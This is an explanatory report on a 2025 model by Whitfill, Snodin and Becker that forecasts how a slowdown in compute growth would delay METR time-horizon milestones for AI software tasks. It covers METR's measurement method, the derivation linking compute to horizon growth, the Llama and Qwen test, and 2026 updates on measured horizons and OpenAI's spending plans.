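# Forecasting AI time horizons when compute growth slows: the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025)

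## The two trends behind the forecast, and why one may slow

Since about 2018, AI developers have put ever more computing power into research and training, and the software tasks that AI systems can complete have become steadily longer. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill of MIT, independent researcher Ben Snodin, and Joel Becker of METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ask what happens to the second trend if the first slows. They conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of task length. Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, AI that succeeds at month-long software tasks half of the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend alone implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. These results assume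 that no software-only singularity comes first, meaning runaway progress in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without needing more compute.

### How METR measures task length

The forecast is based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model is expected to complete at a given success rate, called the reliability. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% reliability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, and an AI agent that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes it several times faster.

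Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), including Becker, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six of these, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, including correcting the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

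Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no such times.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. A logistic regression fits a falling curve to the results, separately for each model:

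p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are parameters that the regression estimates for each model. When t = h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives p = 0.8. This length is h × (1/4)^(1/β), a formula that METR (2026) gives in a March note on its modelling assumptions.

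The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the data of Kwa and colleagues. For example, o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon is five times shorter, it is about 22 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical, o3 would then have a roughly 20% chance of succeeding at nine-hour tasks.

The 50% is an average over tasks, and few individual tasks have a success rate near 50%. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always solves about a third, never solves another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

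### The seven-month trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithms of 12 frontier models' horizons against their release dates, and the points fell close to a straight line. From two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the ratio between the two has stayed about the same. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks but kept the old estimates for the earliest models. It found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, the same as with the old tasks.

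The model uses growth rates, meaning the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the growth rate gives the doubling time in years. A horizon that doubles every seven months (0.583 years) has a growth rate of 0.693 / 0.583, or about 1.19, and multiplies by 3.3 each year. If the growth rate fell by half, the horizon would double every fourteen months and multiply by 1.8 each year.

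Whitfill and colleagues treat a constant growth rate as a stylised fact, an empirical regularity that their theory takes as given. Some evidence already cast doubt on it in 2025. The horizon of o3 was significantly above the long-run trend line, and Kwa and colleagues allowed that growth might have sped up since 2024. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

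### How far to trust the measure

Estimates of any one model's time horizon are imprecise. Writing for METR in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was estimated at about four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. The slope of the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon because some errors affect all models together. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI models, so a test set that happens to include easier ones raises every model's horizon.

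A recent reanalysis supports this. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is tolerable for a forecast of arrival dates, because a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the 2025 pace. The same error would shift the dates by more once growth had slowed.

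The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem for this forecast. METR's enlarged set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours made with this set are unreliable. The month-long milestone is 167 working hours by Kwa and colleagues' count, more than five times the length of the longest task in the set.

Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold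 gains. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but their result means that a doubling has not always represented the same amount of progress, whereas the forecasting model treats all doublings alike.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and can be scored by a program. Nearly all concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Models do worse on messier tasks, although Kwa and colleagues found them improving on those at a similar pace. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Task length is also based on how long the work takes a newcomer. On a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A "month-long task" in the forecast is therefore a well-specified software project that would take a capable person new to it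 a month.

### OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025

The other trend concerns compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. R&D compute consists of training compute, which is used to train models, and experimental compute, which is used to test research ideas, for example in trial runs of a new training method. It excludes the computation used to serve users. Experiments can take up far more R&D compute than training does. In one robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth, following an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI.

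OpenAI does not publish a series of its R&D compute, so the authors built one from the company's spending. They took the spending data from Epoch AI and from OpenAI's Form 990s, the annual returns that tax-exempt organisations file with the US tax authority. Epoch AI's figures already separate R&D from the cost of serving users. For 2018 and 2022, the authors assumed that serving users cost nothing.

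Next they converted dollars into computing operations (FLOP) by reversing a method that Ben Cottier and colleagues devised in 2024 to estimate the cost of training runs. In outline, they divided spending by the hourly price of a chip to get chip-hours, then multiplied by the chip's speed and the share of that speed that real workloads attain. They acknowledge guessing which chips OpenAI used, what the chips cost and how fully OpenAI used them. A constant error in any of these guesses would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, which is what the forecast depends on. An error that grew over the years would matter more because it would change the slope.

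On a logarithmic scale, the resulting series is roughly a straight line from 2018 to 2025, and so is the time horizon of OpenAI's models. The two lines have nearly the same slope, so compute and time horizon multiplied by about the same factor each year. Whitfill and colleagues call this interesting, but their theory requires only that both rates be constant. The similar slopes are weak evidence of a causal link, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates will look proportional on such a chart, whether or not one drives the other. The chart could settle the question only if one of the rates changed.

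### Why compute growth may slow

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, that a compute slowdown is likely soon. A compute slowdown here is a fall in the growth rate of compute, so the amount of compute can keep rising.

They argue in part that a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors will therefore prefer to fund perhaps a tenfold step and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

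How long each step takes depends on the lead time, the wait between planning a new AI model and deploying it. Larger projects run into slower kinds of construction, as the estimates of Edelman and Ho show:

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
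| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In the table's first row, a developer can reserve cloud computers a few days ahead. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running for two months perform on the order of 10^24 operations, about as many as it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Buying tens of thousands of chips means waiting months for delivery. Hundreds of thousands of chips usually need a new building, and a million or more need over a gigawatt of electricity. At $300 billion, the obstacle is the world's supply of chips, because an investment that large could require tens or hundreds of millions of them. The manufacturer TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024.

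The lead time grows by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold steps. This gives Edelman and Ho's rule of about one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute, though more than two of those years come from the last step, which requires a new factory. In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that dollar value was growing about 2.2 times a year. The number of operations grows faster, because each dollar buys more of them over time. If the dollar value kept growing at that rate, the company would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect lengthening lead times to delay it until around 2035.

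The slowdown would first affect a developer's total stock of compute. Training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the developer moved chips from other uses to training. Moving chips from experiments to training would not change R&D compute, the input that Whitfill and colleagues use.

Lead times can also shrink. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, where one to two years is typical. A developer can apply for permits before securing funding, and a government-backed programme could pay for large projects up front. If benchmarks became good enough to predict revenue, investors might not have to wait for deployment either. Edelman and Ho concede that each tenfold step might add only four months "instead of 8", which is hard to reconcile with the full year in their main estimate. They are confident about the direction of the effect but much less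 sure of its size. Whitfill and colleagues cite the article as a reason to take slowdowns seriously, but they use OpenAI's own spending forecast for the size of the slowdown.

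## How compute growth sets time-horizon growth in the model

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, extra compute lengthens time horizons in two ways. Developers can use it to train larger models or to run more experiments, which lead to better training methods. The derivation shows that slower compute growth weakens both effects in proportion.

### From compute to task length

The derivation starts with an equation for Y, the 50% time horizon:

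Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with half the compute, A doubles. The product A × C is effective compute, and F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. At this stage, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume only that F is smooth enough to have a slope.

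Effective compute treats a better algorithm as interchangeable with more compute. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, makes the same simplification, and its developers list it among the model's limitations. Effective compute is a single number, so it cannot distinguish improvements that only reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from those, such as a new architecture, that may make new tasks possible.

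The compute elasticity, γ, is the percentage by which Y rises when C rises by 1% and A stays the same. Because A and C enter the equation only as a product, 1% more A has the same effect as 1% more C. Therefore:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate γ at about 0.45. At that value, doubling training compute without improving the algorithms would lengthen the time horizon by about 37%. Doubling the horizon with compute alone would take about 4.6 times as much.

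### How experiments improve algorithms

For the growth of A, the authors borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is experimental compute. Both λ and β are positive constants, and this β is unrelated to the β in METR's success curve.

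The exponent λ sets how strongly progress responds to experimental compute. If λ = 1, doubling that compute doubles the progress per year. If λ is below 1, progress less than doubles, for instance because some experiments duplicate others.

The term A^(1−β) describes how past progress affects new progress. When β = 1, the term equals 1, so a constant amount of experimental compute adds the same amount to A every year. The growth rate of A therefore falls, since a rise from 1 to 2 is a gain of 100% but a rise from 9 to 10 is a gain of only 11%. With constant compute, the growth rate falls for any β above zero, and it falls faster when β is larger. Each further percentage gain then requires more compute than the last, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find.

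The equation has no term for research labour because Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that compute, rather than labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity.

Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one for the growth rate:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

This growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth of E, and the bottom at β times the growth of A. Setting the two equal gives the steady state:

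growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Algorithmic progress tends to return to this rate. If A grows faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than experimental compute, and the growth of A slows. If A grows more slowly, the reverse happens. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI, so tripling experimental compute every year would nearly triple A every year.

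### What happens when compute growth halves

Suppose that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute. Then C, E and their total all grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into the main result:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

In the multiplier γ × (1 + λ/β), the 1 is the effect of larger training runs and λ/β is the effect of better algorithms. OpenAI's compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so the multiplier should be about 1. The separate estimates of γ (0.45) and λ/β (0.95) give about 0.89, which is fairly close given how rough both are. The forecast doesn't require either estimate, because dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth gives the multiplier directly.

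If the growth rate of R&D compute halves, the growth rate of training compute halves at once, and the growth rate of A halves once it reaches its new steady state. With γ unchanged, the growth rate of the time horizon then halves too, so the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen.

### If the shares of training and experiments change

There is little evidence that the shares are fixed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. These figures cover only about a year at each company, so they cannot show whether the shares are stable. They also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs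 do, so training probably takes a larger share of operations than of spending.

OpenAI does seem to have changed how it divided its R&D compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the company's R&D compute spending was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year.

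In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues show that their result can still hold when the shares change, provided the experimental share equals λ/β times the training share. They call this condition plausible, but with λ/β at 0.95 it would require a nearly even split, far from the one-to-nine split that Denain and Wu found. The proportional result therefore depends on training and experimental compute growing at the same rate.

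Suppose that R&D compute growth halves, but a developer that spends a tenth of its R&D compute on training keeps its training compute growing at the old rate. According to a calculation from the model's equations, horizon growth would at first fall to about 73% of its past rate, instead of 50%. The developer could keep this up for just under four years, until training used all of its R&D compute.

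### Why steady growth implies a power law

So far, γ could have a different value at every level of effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue that it is constant, based on the steady past growth of horizons and compute. If compute grew at a constant rate, the ideas equation implies that A did too, once A had reached its steady state. Everything except γ in the equation for the growth of Y is then constant, so γ must also be constant.

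Only a power law has the same elasticity everywhere:

Y = k × (A × C)^γ

Here k is a constant. Every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, about 2.8 when γ is 0.45. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker accept that they cannot guarantee this relationship will hold beyond 2025, but they think it is reasonable to expect because F has behaved much like a power law over many orders of magnitude.

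If algorithms had instead improved at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to compute, the two straight trend lines would look the same and F would still be a power law. But halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by only about a quarter, because algorithms supply about half of the growth in effective compute and would keep improving at the same rate. The trend lines cannot show whether compute growth causes algorithmic progress, so the proportional result depends on the ideas equation, which the authors assume.

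The same difficulty arises with much longer economic records. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted Jones's equation to US productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014. The two series were so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. When both series grow exponentially, the data can identify at most the ratio λ/β, and only if the equation is right.

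The equation may also not carry over to AI. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones wrote it for a whole economy, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. OpenAI's compute, by contrast, has more than tripled each year.

### How quickly algorithms adjust

The main result holds only once algorithmic progress has settled into its steady state. Whitfill and colleagues say that this adjustment has a half-life of months, because compute is growing so fast, and that a slowdown would lengthen it only slightly. They therefore leave the adjustment out of their forecast.

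They do not publish a formula for the half-life, but one follows from the ideas equation. Near the steady state, the gap between the actual growth of A and its steady-state growth halves every

0.693 / (λ × growth of E) years

The numbers in the rest of this passage are new calculations, not figures from the paper. With λ = 1, the half-life equals the doubling time of experimental compute, which is about seven months at the past growth rate, 14 months at half that rate and 28 months at a quarter of it. "Months" therefore fairly describes the past, but the half-life would exceed two years in a deep slowdown.

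Just after a sudden drop in compute growth, A grows far faster than its new steady state allows, and the early part of the adjustment is quicker than the half-life suggests. Solving the ideas equation in full, again with λ = 1, gives these growth rates of A as percentages of the past rate:

| Compute growth falls to | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
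| half its past rate | 69% | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| a quarter of its past rate | 56% | 43% | 30% | 25% |

Suppose that training compute and algorithms have contributed equally to effective compute, and that compute growth suddenly falls to a quarter of its past rate. The horizon's doubling time would jump from seven months to about 11, because training compute would slow immediately while algorithmic progress would slow only gradually. It would reach about 17 months after one year and 21 after two, then rise slowly towards 28. By the end of the adjustment, time horizons would be roughly one doubling ahead of a forecast that ignored this lag, and distant milestones would arrive roughly two years earlier than in that forecast. If compute growth only halved, they would arrive about half a year earlier.

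The lag could be longer still, because λ may be below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which they attribute to the difficulty of doing research in parallel. If λ were 0.5, every half-life would double. Past trends don't determine λ itself, only its ratio to β.

There is no evidence yet from OpenAI of how algorithmic progress responds to a slowdown in compute growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still showed the company's compute spending growing threefold a year.

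### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

One part of the theory can be checked without waiting for compute to slow. If F is a power law, then

log Y = constant + γ log A + γ log C

Among models built with the same algorithms, log horizon plotted against log training compute should form a straight line with slope γ. Better algorithms should raise the line without changing its slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family differ in size, and so in training compute, but their developer trained them in nearly the same way. The Llama models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Comparing models within a family therefore comes close to holding A fixed. The researchers judged that there were minimal differences in data quality and minimal distillation, in which a small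 model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

For the Llama models, the authors measured time horizons directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does, and they advise giving these results less weight. They inferred the other horizons from scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The method comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It starts with estimates of how long each question takes a person, then finds the horizon at which METR's success curve would predict the model's actual score.

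When only an overall score is available, METR cannot estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the curve, so it assumes a steepness of about 0.6, the average on its own tasks. On those tasks, the resulting horizon estimates were usually within 25% of those from the full method, and always within a factor of two. The error can be larger on other tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, success falls much more steeply with task length, so assuming 0.6 makes modest improvements look large. Such an error would distort the estimate of γ, even if the points still fell on a straight line.

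The authors had 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. They dropped the smallest Qwen model from GPQA because the next size up already scored close to chance. They fitted a single slope to all the points, but allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. (This report calls the slope γ. The authors call it β, a letter they also use in the ideas equation.) The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). An R² of 1 would mean that all the lines were straight and parallel.

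The lines level off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. The frontier models in METR's trend probably kept that ratio closer to constant. To correct for this, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a formula from a 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model, which predicts a language model's training error from its size and the amount of data. For each model, they calculated the smallest amount of compute that could have reached the same error and substituted it for the actual compute. The shared-slope R² rose to 0.949, and the corrected fit gives the 0.45 estimate for γ.

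Whitfill and colleagues consider the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families and shows some levelling off. A curve that flattens as compute rises fits slightly better than a straight line. The high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because larger models in a family nearly always score higher, so even a gently curved relationship would produce a high value. In addition, the 30 points are not independent, because the same models appear on several benchmarks.

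Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also note that the test cannot distinguish their theory from others in which γ is constant. The test concerns only F. It does not involve experimental compute, so it does not test the ideas equation.

Even for F, the test covers only the compute used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, because the models within each family differ in the scale of their pretraining. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, and on letting models reason for longer before they answer. Compute used in these ways may lengthen time horizons by more or less than the same amount used for pretraining, and comparing small and large Llama models can't show which.

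## How long the milestones are delayed

To turn their theory into dates, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a simple rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take the past growth rates of time horizons and compute from OpenAI, the developer with the most data on both. The two rates have been nearly equal, so the forecast horizon grows about as fast as the forecast compute.

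Any slowdown in this forecast comes from the compute figures, because past time horizons show no sign of slowing growth. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve to its data for the same reason. Without a visible bend in the data, small differences in the early measurements would greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling.

### The compute forecast and the resulting dates

Whitfill and colleagues project future compute from OpenAI's forecast of its own spending up to 2030, which Amir Efrati and Sri Muppidi of The Information reported in September 2025. They assume that the number of operations a dollar buys will keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute will keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

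In the model, slower compute growth delays one-month tasks at a 50% success rate by four years, from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years at an 80% success rate. One-week tasks at a 50% success rate come about two years late.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call the scenario primarily illustrative. OpenAI's projection ends in 2030, so the later dates depend on the assumption that compute growth stays constant after that. That assumption matters most for one-month tasks at 80% reliability, which are delayed by seven years, to the late 2030s.

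Readers who expect compute to grow differently can enter their own projection in a web app that the authors released with the paper. The app accepts yearly compute in operations or 2025 dollars and returns the projected time horizon over time. For dollar amounts, it uses the paper's assumption about hardware gains.

### Why harder milestones slip more

A simplified example, which is not the paper's own calculation, shows why the milestones are delayed. In this example, the 50% horizon starts at GPT-5's level of about 2.3 hours in August 2025, doubles every seven months until the start of 2028, and then doubles every 28 months. The slower pace corresponds to compute growing at a quarter of its past rate, or multiplying by about 1.35 a year instead of 3.3.

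Going from a time horizon of 2.3 hours to one month of work (167 hours) takes 6.2 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon reaches that length in March 2029. With the slowdown, 4.1 of the doublings are complete at the start of 2028, when the horizon is about 41 hours. The other two take 57 months instead of 14, which delays the milestone to October 2032.

The 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. To succeed at one-month tasks 80% of the time, a model therefore needs a 50% horizon of about five months, which takes 2.3 further doublings. These doublings all fall after the slowdown, when each takes 21 months longer than before, so they add about four years to the delay.

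| Milestone | Doublings from August 2025 | Date on the old trend | Date with the slowdown | Delay in the example | Delay in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) at 50% | 4.1 | January 2028 | January 2028 | none | about 2 years |
| One month at 50% | 6.2 | March 2029 | October 2032 | 3.6 years | about 4 years |
| One month at 80% | 8.5 | July 2030 | March 2038 | 7.6 years | 7 years |

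In the example, the delay is 21 months for each doubling still needed when compute growth slows. Harder milestones need more doublings, and the extra ones all happen at the slow pace. Whitfill and colleagues explain their own results the same way. The 50% horizon is ahead of the 80% horizon, so more of its doublings toward any given task length happen while growth is still fast.

In the example, AI reaches the milestone of one-week tasks just as the slowdown begins, so the example doesn't reproduce the paper's two-year delay for that milestone. The paper's forecast must fall behind the old trend earlier than the example does. The paper's delays also grow less from one milestone to the next, which suggests a doubling time after the slowdown closer to 20 months than 28.

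The delays depend heavily on when the slowdown starts. Each year it is postponed allows another 1.7 fast doublings and shortens each later delay by three years. If compute growth held up until the start of 2029, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability only about seven months late. Like the paper's forecast, the example ignores the gradual adjustment of algorithms, so it overstates the longest delays.

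Milestones that require very high reliability would be delayed much longer. If the success curve kept its shape, a 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Reaching the same horizon at 99% reliability would therefore take 7.7 more doublings than at 50%, adding over 13 years to the delay. This estimate is speculative because METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

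### If extra compute has diminishing returns

Because the lines in the Llama and Qwen data level off somewhat at the top, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also refitted the data with an elasticity that can vary with training compute:

γ = b × C^ρ

Here b and ρ are fitted constants. If ρ is zero, the elasticity is constant, as in the main model. The fitted ρ is negative, so each further 1% increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller percentage than the last. If ρ were −0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would lower the elasticity by 11%.

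This curve has an R² of 0.972, compared with 0.949 for the straight lines. To forecast with it, the authors choose the value of λ/β that best matches the past growth in horizons. The forecast delay for one-week tasks at 50% success then rises from two years to seven.

The delay lengthens because diminishing returns raise the compute that each milestone requires. More of that compute has to come after 2028, when it grows slowly, so a one-week task is delayed in the way a harder milestone is in the main forecast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore describe their main delays as a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

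The evidence for diminishing returns is weak, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as a straight line. The frontier trend is also evidence against them. If the elasticity fell while compute kept growing at a steady rate, horizon growth would slow, but it has sped up since 2024.

### Time horizons measured in 2026

The first sign of a faster trend in 2026 came in January, when METR revised its task set. It increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the revised set, compared with 165 days on the old one.

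Much of that difference comes from the change in tasks rather than from new models. On the revised set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% to three hours and 34 minutes. These changes make the trend line steeper, because they lower its early points and raise its recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

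Even forecasters who allowed for some acceleration were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Extending the 2019–2025 trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours gave slightly less than 20 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model.

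In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If the horizon had doubled every seven months since GPT-5, it would have been roughly 10 hours by then and would not have reached 27 hours until September 2027. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in about September 2027. This is before the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues assume, so a slowdown in 2028 would not delay that milestone.

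The November figures also come from a changed set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that some of the added tasks are far longer than any in the original set and some are more open-ended. A horizon of 27 hours on the changed set is therefore not strictly comparable with GPT-5's 2.3 hours on the original.

New tasks cannot explain all of the acceleration, though. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days, or about 3.6 months. The seven-month figure is longer because it also includes slower growth from earlier years. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. That slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year.

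Even this estimate could be too low. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for hard tasks too short compared with those for easy ones. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Progress looks slower on work that a program cannot score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work at Google, and Naam finds the gap is widening.

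A gap this large would matter much more after a slowdown. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at the November pace but nearly 12 years at 28 months each. So even if AI reaches a one-month time horizon on METR's tasks in 2027, the model could still imply a long wait for AI that does a month of ordinary research work.

### Whether compute growth sped up too

If the old ratio between the growth rates of time horizons and R&D compute still held, a 3.6-month doubling time would require R&D compute to grow about tenfold a year. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's compute spending is growing only threefold a year. To make up the difference, each dollar would have to buy more than three times as many operations every year, far beyond the usual pace of hardware progress. OpenAI's compute growth has therefore probably not sped up enough to explain the faster trend. The comparison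 is imperfect because METR's trend includes models from other developers, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and those developers' compute may have grown faster.

OpenAI's plans have changed several times since the forecast that Whitfill and colleagues used. In October 2025, Altman spoke of spending $1.4 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2033. The company's finance chief later told investors it would be $600 billion by 2030. Shi (2026), in *$600 billion to $750 billion: OpenAI reportedly raises its compute spending forecast sharply*, notes that this was not simply a cut, because the later figure covered a shorter period and only compute.

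By July 2026 OpenAI had raised its expected compute spending to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from that month put the total for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, 43% above the February figure. Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the higher total covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a broader definition. The presentation also assumes that annual revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

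A larger total doesn't necessarily mean faster growth. If OpenAI's spending were 43% higher in every year, its growth rate would stay the same, and so would the rule's predicted horizon growth. The forecast would change only if the extra spending came mostly in the later years. The totals also include the cost of serving users, whereas the rule uses R&D compute alone.

Even the $856 billion plan implies that spending growth will slow. If spending tripled every year from 2026 to 2030 and totaled $856 billion, OpenAI would spend only about $7 billion in 2026, less than the roughly $9 billion it was on course to spend on R&D compute alone in 2025. If spending instead starts at $27 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, it can only about double each year after that. A higher starting point would leave room for even less growth.

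Existing contracts suggest a similar slowdown. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, estimates that the deals OpenAI has disclosed total $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. Yang (2026) reports this estimate in *Bernstein: OpenAI's compute infrastructure spending may reach $614 billion by 2030* and notes that it assumes every contract runs to schedule. New contracts could raise or postpone the peak, and construction delays could reduce the spending before it.

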